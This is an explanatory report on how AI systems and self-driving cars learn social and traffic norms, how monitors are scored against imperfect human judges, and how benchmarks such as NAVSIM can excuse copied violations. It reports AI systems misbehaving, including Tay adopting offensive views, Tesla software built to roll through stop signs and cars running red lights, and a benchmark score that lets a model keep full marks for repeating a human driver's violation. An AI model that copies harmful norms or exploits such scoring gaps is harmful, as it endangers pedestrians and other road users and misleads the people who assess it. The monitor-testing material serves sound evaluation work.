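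SCAI's *Question 6*, from an AI conference hosted by Singapore, calls alignment with user intent or human values "a double-edged sword". Olson gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Within 15 hours it was calling feminism a cancer, and Microsoft took it down the same day. Olson thinks a system that learns all its norms from data will have good ones only by luck.

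He proposes giving the system a few very general moral axioms, such as a prohibition on harming others, that no data can override. The system would still learn what people around it believe and could report those beliefs accurately. But before adopting a moral norm as its own, it would have to trace the norm back to an axiom. It could still learn conventions from evidence alone, because they need no such justification.

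Olson would test this with a method psychologists have used to find out whether children distinguish morality from convention. An engineer first trains the system on ordinary verdicts, and then on the same verdicts reversed, with some bogus exceptions such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system should revise its verdicts about conventions but keep its moral judgements. On our street, it should accept that drivers now thank each other by flashing their lights instead of raising a hand, but not that it may pass the school at 90. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) develops the proposal into a working reasoner and defines morality as objective norms that may not exist in the mind or behaviour of any population, which is roughly the fourth target in the table.

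Olson himself raises the objection that somebody has to write the axioms, so a system that obeys them because its makers said so is still relying on what some people believe. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on one society's outlook, but says he takes the objection seriously. Abstract axioms are also better at ruling out norms than at replacing them. "Do not harm others" rules out 90 outside the school, and an axiom of equal worth would rule out the hostel exception. Neither settles the choice between 50 and 55, because any speed carries some risk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that some values may have no common scale, in which case no amount of data would show how to weigh minutes against injuries.

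### Norms that change

A system that learns a good norm can be out of date a year later. When Gillian Hadfield repeated her ICML talk a few weeks later, she argued that norms are the temporary outcome of many people watching, copying and punishing one another, so a developer can't collect them once and store them. She cited how quickly expectations about wearing masks shifted during COVID. She wants machines to have *normative competence*, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it accepts, rather than a list of norms. People can do this anywhere, she says, largely by noticing what others punish and which authorities they look to. At the time of the talk, her lab was testing whether language-model agents do better as newcomers when prompted to attend to punishment.

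Automated cars would change the norms they are built to learn. If half the cars on the street keep to 50, typical conduct moves towards 50, and drivers may come to resent anyone who does 58. A system that treats this shift as new evidence of what people accept is partly learning from its own influence, so the engineer should keep data from human drivers separate.

An audience member asked Hadfield whether AI agents should be allowed to change norms. She replied that people have to decide this through their own institutions, which for her range from courts to arguments over who left the milk out. Following a community's institutions doesn't give an agent the right to take part in them. Another questioner feared that institutions would drift away from human interests once machines did much of the institutions' work. Hadfield shared some of this worry, and said that corporations, which are artificial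 agents with legal rights, may already have had too much influence on the law.

### Who may set the standard

These arguments favour different targets for different norms. An engineer could go through the following steps for each one.

1. **Check whether the norm is mainly a way of coordinating.** If so, as with the raised hand, copy typical conduct.
2. **Ask whether people endorse the common departures from it once they know the facts.** If they do, the departure is part of the norm. If they don't, aim for the endorsed norm and keep to it more reliably than people do.
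3. **Check how good the evidence is.** If the inferred norm rests on few judgements, or drivers and pedestrians disagree, drive as a competent and careful person would until somebody with authority has settled the matter.
4. **Check the norm against the moral constraints.** If it fails, as the hostel exception does, the system should refuse to follow it and tell people why.
5. **If a better norm seems possible, propose it.** The car can report near misses outside the school to the council, but it should not impose a limit of 20 on the street by itself.
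6. **Set a date to repeat the process,** and repeat it sooner if sanctions change.

People who endorse a driving norm already want drivers to keep to it, so the developer can make the car follow it more reliably without asking anyone. Changing how strict the norm is requires permission from the people who have to live with it. The owner may ask her car to drive more gently than the norm requires, within reason, but not less gently. Neither she nor the developer can waive a limit that protects people on the pavement.

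For the street as a whole, the obvious authority is the council, which answers to drivers and pedestrians alike and can change the sign. It can't rule on every doubtful case, so Hadfield suggests adding something like a jury, in which twelve ordinary people decide whether a piece of conduct is acceptable. A jury drawn from the whole neighbourhood would also have to include people from the hostel. The jury could still endorse a bad norm, so the moral constraints should bind it too, and people outside the company that sells the car should have a say in writing them.

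## Testing a monitor when the human reference is itself wrong

Engineers usually test how well a monitor applies its chosen norm by showing the same clips to the monitor and a person, then counting how often they agree. The person's verdict is the *reference judgement*, and the engineer scores the monitor against it. But people also misjudge clips, so the test can count a monitor's correct verdict as an error.

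We can call a verdict mistaken only if we have a right answer, which here is the verdict most residents would reach if they knew the facts and had time to think. They would still disagree about some clips. The engineer should leave those clips out when counting mistakes and check separately whether the monitor reports them as disputed.

### Why agreement misleads

Suppose the judge is wrong on a share r of the clips, the monitor is wrong on a share m, and both are wrong on a share b. The judge alone is wrong on r − b of the clips, and the monitor alone on m − b. With only two possible verdicts, they agree on all the other clips, including those they both get wrong:

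agreement = 1 − r − m + 2b

If their errors are independent, b = r × m. The table shows the result for a judge who is wrong 15% of the time.

| What the engineer compares with the judge | Wrong | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect monitor | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| A monitor with few, independent errors | 5% | 0.75% | 81.5% |
| A second person as good as the judge | 15% | 2.25% | 74.5% |
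| A monitor that copies the judge's mistakes | 15% | 15% | 100% |

The monitor that copies the judge gets the top score, although it is no better than the judge. A monitor trained on the judge's own verdicts may well learn to copy the judge's mistakes, at least those that follow a pattern.

A monitor can agree with a human judge more often than two people agree with each other and still be wrong on 15% of clips. For example, where two people agree on 74.5% of clips, such a monitor scores 81.5% against the judge if both are wrong on the same 5.75% of clips.

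Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derived limits on accuracy from agreement rates. If people tend to be right about the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of the rate at which they agree with one another. For two people whose true accuracy is 85% and who agree on 74.5% of clips, this upper limit is 86.3%. The monitor's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with a pooled human verdict, such as a majority vote, but only if the monitor is more likely to be right than wrong on the clips where the pooled verdict is wrong. If this lower limit is above the upper limit for people, the monitor is more accurate than the average person. The monitor with 5% errors would pass this test, because it would agree with the majority of three independent judges on 89.5% of clips.

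A monitor that copies people's mistakes breaks the condition. Suppose a bad camera angle misleads 60% of people on a fifth of the clips, and everyone judges the rest correctly. A typical person is right on 88% of clips, and two people agree on 90.4%, so the cap is 95.1%. A monitor that always gives the majority verdict of a large panel agrees with the panel every time and passes the test, but it is right on only 80% of clips, fewer than a typical person. Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on tasks with known answers, such as picking the most common colour in an image, and advise others to collect some known answers.

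### Improving the reference

A panel's majority vote removes mistakes that its members make independently, but not mistakes they share, such as one caused by the camera angle. To correct a shared mistake, someone has to look again with more time and better information, such as a second camera angle or the driver's own account.

This kind of adjudication is expensive, so an engineer may want to limit it to some of the clips. These should include the clips on which the judge and the monitor disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. Out of 1,000 clips, the judge with 15% errors and the monitor with 5% would disagree on about 185. A perfect adjudicator would side with the monitor on about 142 of them and with the judge on about 43, which is good evidence for the monitor. The copying monitor never disagrees with the judge, so its errors can only be found in the sample of agreements.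 In 100 such clips, the adjudicator would find about 15 errors with the copying monitor and about one with the other. The adjudicator shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge and which from the monitor.

The engineer can also stage some cases, for example by hiring a driver to pass a dummy cyclist at a measured distance and for a known reason. The engineer then knows the facts, but residents still have to say whether the pass was acceptable. A monitor that misjudges staged cases has a problem, but because these cases tend to be clearer than real ones, a monitor that judges them correctly may still do badly in ordinary traffic.

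Whatever the reference, the engineer should count *false alarms*, where the monitor flags acceptable conduct, separately from *misses*, where it passes a violation, because a single accuracy figure can hide a rise in one behind a fall in the other. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether detailed plans by AI agents were safe. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans unaided, but only 81.2% with one kind of help from a language model and 84.9% with another. They got better at recognising the safe plans, but for a reviewer whose job is to stop unsafe plans, that gain doesn't make up for the extra misses.

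### Setting the threshold when violations are rare

Most monitors produce a score, and somebody has to choose how high it must be before the monitor flags a clip. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of missing a violation instead of catching it. If a clip has a probability p of showing a violation, flagging it costs (1 − p) × F on average and passing it costs p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

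p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs €10 and a miss €190, the monitor should flag any clip with more than a 5% chance of showing a violation. If a miss costs €40, the threshold rises to 20%.

Suppose 1% of trips break the norm, so 10,000 trips include 100 violations. A lenient threshold catches 95% of violations but also flags 5% of acceptable trips. A strict one catches 60% and flags 0.5% of acceptable trips. ("Lenient" here means that the monitor needs less evidence before it raises an alarm; the norm is the same.)

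| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold | Never flag anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 95 | 60 | 0 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 50 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 16% | 55% | – |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 99.1% | 99% |
| Total cost if a miss costs €190 | €5,900 | €8,100 | €19,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs €40 | €5,150 | €2,100 | €4,000 |

With the lenient threshold, the monitor classifies 95% of both kinds of trip correctly, but five out of six flags are false because acceptable trips are 99 times as common. This threshold is still the cheapest choice if a miss costs €190. Moving to it from the strict threshold adds 480 flags, of which 35, or about 7%, are correct. That is above the 5% threshold but well below 20%. Overall accuracy doesn't help in choosing between them, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

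Engineers often test on a set in which half the clips are violations, to avoid collecting thousands of ordinary clips. On such a set, 95% of the lenient monitor's flags would be correct. The rates of misses and false alarms may be the same on the street, but the share of correct flags won't be, so the engineer has to recalculate it using the real rate of violations there.

An imperfect judge is also a much worse reference when violations are rare. Suppose the judge is wrong about 15% of violations and 15% of acceptable trips. Of the 10,000 trips, the judge correctly condemns 85 and wrongly condemns 1,485. A perfect monitor flags only the 100 real violations, so measured against this judge's verdicts, it appears to miss 95% of violations. Separate counts are only as accurate as the reference, so the engineer needs adjudicated verdicts on the condemned trips before calculating a miss rate.

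### Language models and everyday norms

Language models can predict fairly well what people will call acceptable, which makes them attractive as monitors or substitutes for human judges. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 settings to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Four models estimated each scenario's average rating, and the study compared their average errors with each participant's average distance from the group average.

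| Model | Average error | Share of participants further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

These predictions are impressive, but a model can predict the average rating better than an individual does without having better judgment. Suppose half the residents give driving at 58 on a dry afternoon a 2 and the other half give it an 8. The average is 5, so every resident is off by 3 points. A model that answers 5 matches the average exactly, even though no resident chose that rating. If the same camera angle misled all the residents, a model could also come closer to the average than any of them by predicting their shared mistake.

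The participants also gave their own ratings, while the models estimated the group's average. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting a shared standard. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, asked 320 people to estimate the average too, and six models still clearly outperformed the average person. This answers the objection that the tasks differed, but it isn't an independent replication because it used the same scenarios and ratings.

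Both studies found that models share errors. In the first, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. All four models underrated mumbling at the cinema by at least 2 points, perhaps because they missed that mumbling is the considerate way to talk there. Because of such shared errors, pooling several models' estimates helped little in the follow-up. Pooling people's estimates helped a lot, because their errors were larger but more varied, and groups that mixed people and models did best. An engineer who tests one language model against another's verdicts may be measuring the errors they share.

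Success with American norms doesn't carry over to other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models' estimates differed between societies by less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive about a given scenario, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33. The survey relied on convenience samples, mostly of students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates. A monitor built on such a model could therefore do well in American tests and still misjudge ordinary conduct in a country such as Algeria.

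Human ratings also go out of date. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, report a drift in norms. If a monitor were scored against a fixed set of old ratings, this drift would gradually make some correct verdicts look wrong and some wrong ones look correct.

### Combining people and machines

If a person and a monitor make different mistakes, each could correct the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters had to classify each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave its most common verdict. When its confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several people replaced the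 AI's.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person, on average | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, or people where it is unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

The first gain came from 280 sentences, on which people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences, or 1.6% of the whole set. The second gain came when people saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its verdict. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse on the sentences the AI had got wrong.

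These gains may be fragile. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same data they used to measure the improvement. When the raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The answers treated as correct also came from human raters, though careful ones.

Later studies have had less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%, but it did not rise significantly on questions the model got wrong.

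Shi and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on 3,957 items related to AI safety. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of them and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the correct answer whenever either source had it would have scored 78.0%. No rule for choosing between them came close to that on average. Even with the best rule for each of 260 set-ups, the combinations averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. People's errors were less correlated with a model's (0.41) than two models' errors were with each other (0.60), but no method reliably identified when to trust the people.

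They also found that when people saw Sonnet's suggested answers, their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the agreement formula, this raises b, the share of cases that both the judge and the monitor get wrong. A judge who sees the monitor's verdict first will therefore tend to make the monitor look better than it is, so the engineer should collect the judge's verdict before showing any help.

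### When a monitor is better than typical

To show that a monitor is better than a typical person, an engineer needs to give typical people the same test. They should judge the same clips with the same information, without seeing the monitor's verdicts, and adjudicators who contributed to neither set of verdicts should score both. This compares the monitor with one person at a time, so it may beat the average resident and still lose to a panel's majority vote, as an AI with 78% accuracy would have done in Jain and colleagues' study.

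The clearest evidence that the monitor is better than a typical person would be fewer misses and no more false alarms, on clips the engineer didn't use to build the monitor or set its threshold. The test needs enough violations to show this. Suppose a typical person misses 15% of violations. If the monitor misses 1 out of 20, a 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so it could easily be worse than the person. If it misses 5 out of 100, the interval runs from about 2% to 11%. If 1% of trips contain a violation, finding 100 violations takes about 10,000 trips. The advantage should also hold separately in rain, in darkness and at the school gate, since a monitor that does well on dry afternoons could have a good average and still miss the violations people care about most.

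If the monitor has fewer misses but more false alarms, it may just have a lower threshold for raising an alarm. The engineer can then claim only that its errors do less harm on average than a typical person's, given a stated base rate and stated weights for misses and false alarms. People on the pavement bear most of the harm from misses and drivers bear most of the harm from false alarms, so neither the engineer nor the company should set those weights alone.

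## Driving: learning from people who break traffic rules

Developers often train self-driving cars on recordings of human drivers, who routinely break traffic rules. A car that learns from them needs some way to tell which violations to copy, and the same problem arises in the benchmarks that score such cars.

### How often drivers break the rules

Speeding is the best-measured violation. On free-flowing British roads in 2024, 44% of cars exceeded the limit on motorways, but 9% did on single carriageways with the 60 mph national limit, according to the *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*. On 30 mph roads, the share was 42% by day and 56% at night. Most of these drivers were only slightly over the limit, and 4% of cars exceeded it by more than 10 mph. The survey leaves out junctions, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the share of cars speeding across the whole road network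 is probably lower.

American drivers seem to speed more. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, measured free-flowing traffic in 2015 and found that 68% was speeding on freeways and similar roads, and 56% to 58% on other main roads. Between 16% and 19% was at least 10 mph over the limit.

Comparable official figures for rolling stops and close following are hard to find. Roadside counters record speeds automatically, but counting rolling stops requires watching individual junctions. Close following is even harder to measure, because a short gap may mean that a driver is tailgating or that another car has just cut in.

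### What an imitator learns, and how developers correct it

How often an imitator speeds depends on how it copies human drivers. On British 30 mph roads, one that reproduces the full range of human behaviour will exceed the limit on about 43% of its trips, while one that drives at the average speed will do 30 mph and stay within the limit. Averaging wouldn't help at the few 20 mph sites in the British survey, where 76% of cars were over the limit, though those sites are not typical of 20 mph roads.

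The simplest correction is to delete rule-breaking trips before training. At those 20 mph sites, this would throw away three-quarters of the data. It would also remove tolerated exceptions, such as crossing the centre line to pass a parked lorry, so the car would have no example of what to do when one blocks its lane. Another option is a fixed rule that rejects any plan to cross a red light, but this works only if the car detects the light correctly.

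Penalties are more flexible. Developers can set them by hand, or estimate them with the constraint-inference methods described earlier. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a driving model on scored alternatives to the path that the human driver took, instead of on that path alone. The scores come from NAVSIM, a public benchmark in which a model receives images from a real drive and plans the next four seconds. Its original formula is

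score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC is 1 if the car never comes too close to hitting anything, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable.

Suppose a recorded driver on our street squeezes past a cyclist. He gets full marks for progress and comfort but fails on time to collision (TTC), so he scores (5 + 0 + 2)/12, or 0.58. Waiting behind the cyclist might reduce progress to 0.6 but pass on TTC, for a score of (3 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.83. Passing the cyclist by mounting the pavement scores 0. An imitator learns to squeeze past as he did, but a model trained on the scored alternatives can learn to wait.

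*Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* also uses driving direction to help decide which alternatives the model may learn from, although direction has no weight in this formula. *CLOVER* (2026) uses the same score as its main measure of how good a planned path is, and *DriveFuture* (2026) describes a rule-based planner that generates many paths and picks the one with the highest score.

A model trained this way inherits the gaps in the score. No component of the score checks the speed limit, so a car doing 58 on our street would lose no points for speeding. Developers test the model with the same score, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

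### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's engineers programmed rolling stops directly into Full Self-Driving (Beta) rather than having the software learn them from data. The system drives the car while a human supervises. The rolling-stop function let the car pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h).

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions that all had to be met for the car to go through a junction without coming to a complete stop. The owner had to have enabled the function, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, and its speed had to be below 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction needed a limit of 30 mph or less, and visibility had to be sufficient. The software also had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Motor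 Authority adds that owners had to choose a driving profile called "Assertive" rather than the milder "Chill" or "Average".

These conditions seem meant to describe an exception that people tolerate. Many people would probably excuse a driver who crept through an empty junction on a quiet street.

Tesla released the function in October 2020. It met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the function through a software update. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or warranty claims related to the function, but it told owners in its *Important Safety Recall* letter that the cars had a safety defect.

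The recall report describes the safety risk as a possible increase in collisions when a car enters the junction without stopping. The baseline is a car that stops, so it was no defence that many human drivers also roll through. However, Tesla decided on the recall voluntarily, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if it had contested the point.

Requiring a complete stop also makes engineering sense. The conditions for a rolling stop depended on what the software detected, so a pedestrian it missed would not have prevented one. A complete stop gives the car, its supervisor and the pedestrian more time to notice the mistake. Human drivers miss pedestrians too, but when a fleet runs the same software, every car in it can make the same mistake.

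A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the beta software. Fortune (2023) reported that the software didn't always follow speed limits, and that the recall notice listed failing to stop completely as an example of unsafe behaviour at junctions.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a wider inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance software, covering about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. In most reports, the car ran a red light or drove into an oncoming lane. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured someone.

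Hardly anyone would tolerate these violations, unlike the rolling stop, and they don't look much like copied habits. In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped at the red light and then driven on. Several incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Both details suggest that the software misread the signals, which would make these errors more like a driver's false belief about the light than a deliberate violation. But NHTSA has not announced a cause.

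The law makes the human driver responsible for supervising the software, so NHTSA is asking in particular whether the car's unexpected moves leave the driver time to intervene. In December 2025 it sent Tesla *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which describes an inquiry into how well the software detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. A less established outlet, 32cars.ru, put the count at 80 or more by then in *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla's FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. According to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*, Tesla extended its deadline for replying until February 2026, with more than 8,000 potential incidents under scrutiny. These incidents have not been confirmed as violations.

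NHTSA's traffic-violation inquiry was still open in March 2026, when the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reported that the agency had moved a separate investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, to a more serious stage. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the first inquiry by mid-October 2026.

A newer case concerns cars with no supervising driver. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reports that NHTSA opened a file on 9 October 2026 to consider a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. The agency estimates that there are about 1,000 of these cars. The evidence so far is thin, with three videos, four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

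### When the benchmark excuses what the human did

The second version of NAVSIM checks more rules than the first, and it also makes allowances for human conduct. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, give its extended score as

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC penalises driving against the traffic, TLC penalises crossing a red light, and LK penalises straying from the middle of the lane. HC and EC measure comfort. Before the calculation, each component passes through a filter:

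filtered component = 1 if the human driver scored 0 on it in the same scene; otherwise the tested car's own score

The supplement by Cao and colleagues describes a scene in which a lorry hides a green signal for a right turn, and the dataset wrongly labels the light red. The researchers checked the surrounding video frames and confirmed it was green. Suppose a tested car turns right, as the human driver did, and gets 0.9 for progress and full marks for everything else except TLC. The second part of the formula is (5 + 4.5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16, or 0.97. The car correctly keeps this score with the filter, whereas a TLC of 0 would otherwise reduce the whole score to 0.

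Suppose the light really was red and the human driver ran it. The labels and scores are the same as before, so a car that also runs the light still gets 0.97 if nothing comes close to hitting it. A car that stops gets no credit for stopping and may score lower on progress.

Cao and colleagues introduced the filter to excuse labelling errors and legitimate manoeuvres. Their other example is a narrow turn past a stationary car, which drivers commonly make safely but which fails the fixed threshold for time to collision (TTC). Waiving the rule is right in both examples. But the filter also excuses any violation by the human driver, whether accidental or deliberate. It treats one person's conduct on one occasion as proof that the rule shouldn't apply, although that person may have broken it because he was late for work.

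The filter also applies only when the human driver scores 0, and it then removes the whole penalty. A car's DDC score depends on the greatest distance it travels against the traffic in any one second: 1 for less than 2 metres, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 for 6 metres or more. Suppose a careful driver uses the oncoming lane to get round a parked lorry at 18 km/h, covering 5 metres per second. She scores 0.5, so the filter doesn't apply, and a car that copies her exactly loses half its marks. Another driver does it at 25 km/h, covering about 7 metres per second. He scores 0, which triggers the filter, so a car tested on his scene can use the oncoming lane at any speed without a DDC penalty.

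A better filter would waive a penalty only when the tested car's violation is no worse than the human's, and only after someone has checked the video. Checking the videos seems feasible, since the benchmark's public leaderboard uses only 450 real scenes. (It also uses 5,462 synthetic ones, which show the model what it would see from slightly different positions.) Where the label is wrong, correcting it would be better than waiving the penalty.

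The evidence that the benchmark works doesn't cover its traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort components. Cao and colleagues left these out when they compared the benchmark with a fuller simulation, because the other simulator didn't support them. Across 83 driving programs, the score without these components explained 80% of the variation in the fuller simulation's results, against 70% for the best earlier method.

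The date of a NAVSIM score also matters, because the developers fixed a bug in the filter on 29 September 2025, according to the changelog reproduced on Gitpedia. *DriveFuture* marks scores from before the fix with an asterisk, and *CodeWAM* (2026) uses the corrected version.

### Rewarding likeness

In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, by contrast, copying violations is useful. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, invites researchers to build simulated road users and scores these agents on how closely they resemble recorded road users. A self-driving car will meet drivers who speed, so a simulation in which everyone keeps to the limit would be too easy a test. Because the challenge rewards this copying, a high score is not evidence that an agent would drive well.

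The score also measures more than likeness. Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and driving off the road make up half of it, so failures count for more than ordinary driving. Some of the recorded collisions are labelling errors. Waymo added a measure of traffic-light violations in 2025.

The table compares how the two benchmarks and a score based only on written rules would treat the same conduct.

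| Conduct | Written rules only | NAVSIM's extended score | Likeness to recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses a green light labelled red, as the human did | Penalty | No penalty | Favoured |
| Runs a real red light, as the human did | Penalty | No penalty | Favoured |
| Runs a real red light where the human stopped | Penalty | Penalty | Marked down |
| Drives at 50 where the recorded drivers do 58 | Full marks | Limit not checked | Marked down |

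None of them separates the first row from the second. That takes a correct label, or someone who looks at the video.

### Whether a law-abiding car surprises people

Being predictable to other drivers may sometimes mean copying their violations. If most of the traffic on a freeway is over the limit, a car that keeps to it forces others to brake or overtake. In an NHTSA survey of 5,680 American drivers in 2022 and 2023, 91% thought people should keep pace with the flow of traffic, and 87% thought everyone should obey the speed limit because it is the law. At least 78% must therefore have agreed with both, although drivers can't do both when the traffic is speeding.

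The argument is weaker where fewer people speed. On British 30 mph roads most cars keep to the limit, so a car doing 30 should surprise nobody. The argument also gives little support to Tesla's rolling stop. The feature worked only when the software detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, so if the software was right, there was hardly anyone to surprise.

Drivers also don't want the flow of traffic alone to determine how fast people drive. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Attitudes Toward Speeding* (2026), nearly three-quarters of American drivers supported automated enforcement in areas with a high potential for speed-related crashes, and 88% supported a greater police presence there.

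According to news reports, Waymo has made its robotaxis more assertive. This suggests that too much caution has drawbacks, but it isn't evidence that breaking rules makes anyone safer. A car can be assertive within the law, for example by taking its turn promptly at a junction or moving forward to show that it is about to go. Tesla's "Assertive" profile went further by letting the owner choose a violation that also put other people at risk.

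Developers could test the argument by comparing how often drivers behind an automated car brake hard when it keeps to the limit and when it follows the traffic. They could also reduce the surprise without letting the car speed. A car programmed to drive at 50 on our street can slow down gradually as it approaches, instead of braking at the sign.

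## Driving: comparing automated vehicles with human drivers

Companies that run driverless cars often claim that their cars drive better than people. Whether this is true depends on which people the cars are compared with, and on whether driving better means only crashing less or also following the rules. The best evidence is about Waymo, which publishes how many miles its driverless cars cover.

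### Three kinds of human benchmark

The simplest benchmark is the average crash rate of human drivers, measured in crashes per million miles. Researchers usually calculate it from police reports and official traffic estimates. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so an automated car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

Waymo also uses a stricter benchmark, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). It is a simulated driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", whose reaction times and evasive manoeuvres come from data on real drivers. Waymo tests NIEON and its own software in the same emergencies, such as another car running a red light. For each emergency, it simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps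 the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. The software must do at least as well as NIEON overall in each group of similar emergencies, but not in every emergency.

Kusano and colleagues say that no human driver performs as well as NIEON, because everybody looks away from the road at times. When they replaced the driver who had to react with NIEON in reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. But each test begins with somebody else doing something surprising, so the tests measure how well a driver responds to danger. They provide little evidence about whether a more cautious driver would have slowed down beforehand.

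The third benchmark is legal, and it does cover caution. A draft international standard quoted by Kusano and colleagues gives the example of requiring a system to prevent any accident that a "competent and careful human driver" could prevent. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, uses the same phrase for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its guidance gives figures for how such a driver would respond in particular emergencies, including how long the driver takes to start braking when another car cuts in. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government plans to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. Neither law applies in the United States, where Waymo's cars had the incidents described below.

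### Waymo's crash rate in four cities

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares automated vehicles with average drivers. The comparison had to account for a large difference in reporting. People fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, while companies had to report any physical contact to NHTSA, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

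The researchers started with 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024, involving several companies. They removed those that were not on a public road, were not really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. They based the human rate on police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars.

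| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

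The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% lower. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two crashes. With one, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. The gap between Phoenix and San Francisco is harder to interpret. Arizona's lower threshold for reporting damage ($300, compared with $1,000 in California) may raise the human rate in Phoenix. In San Francisco, Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, while the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas.

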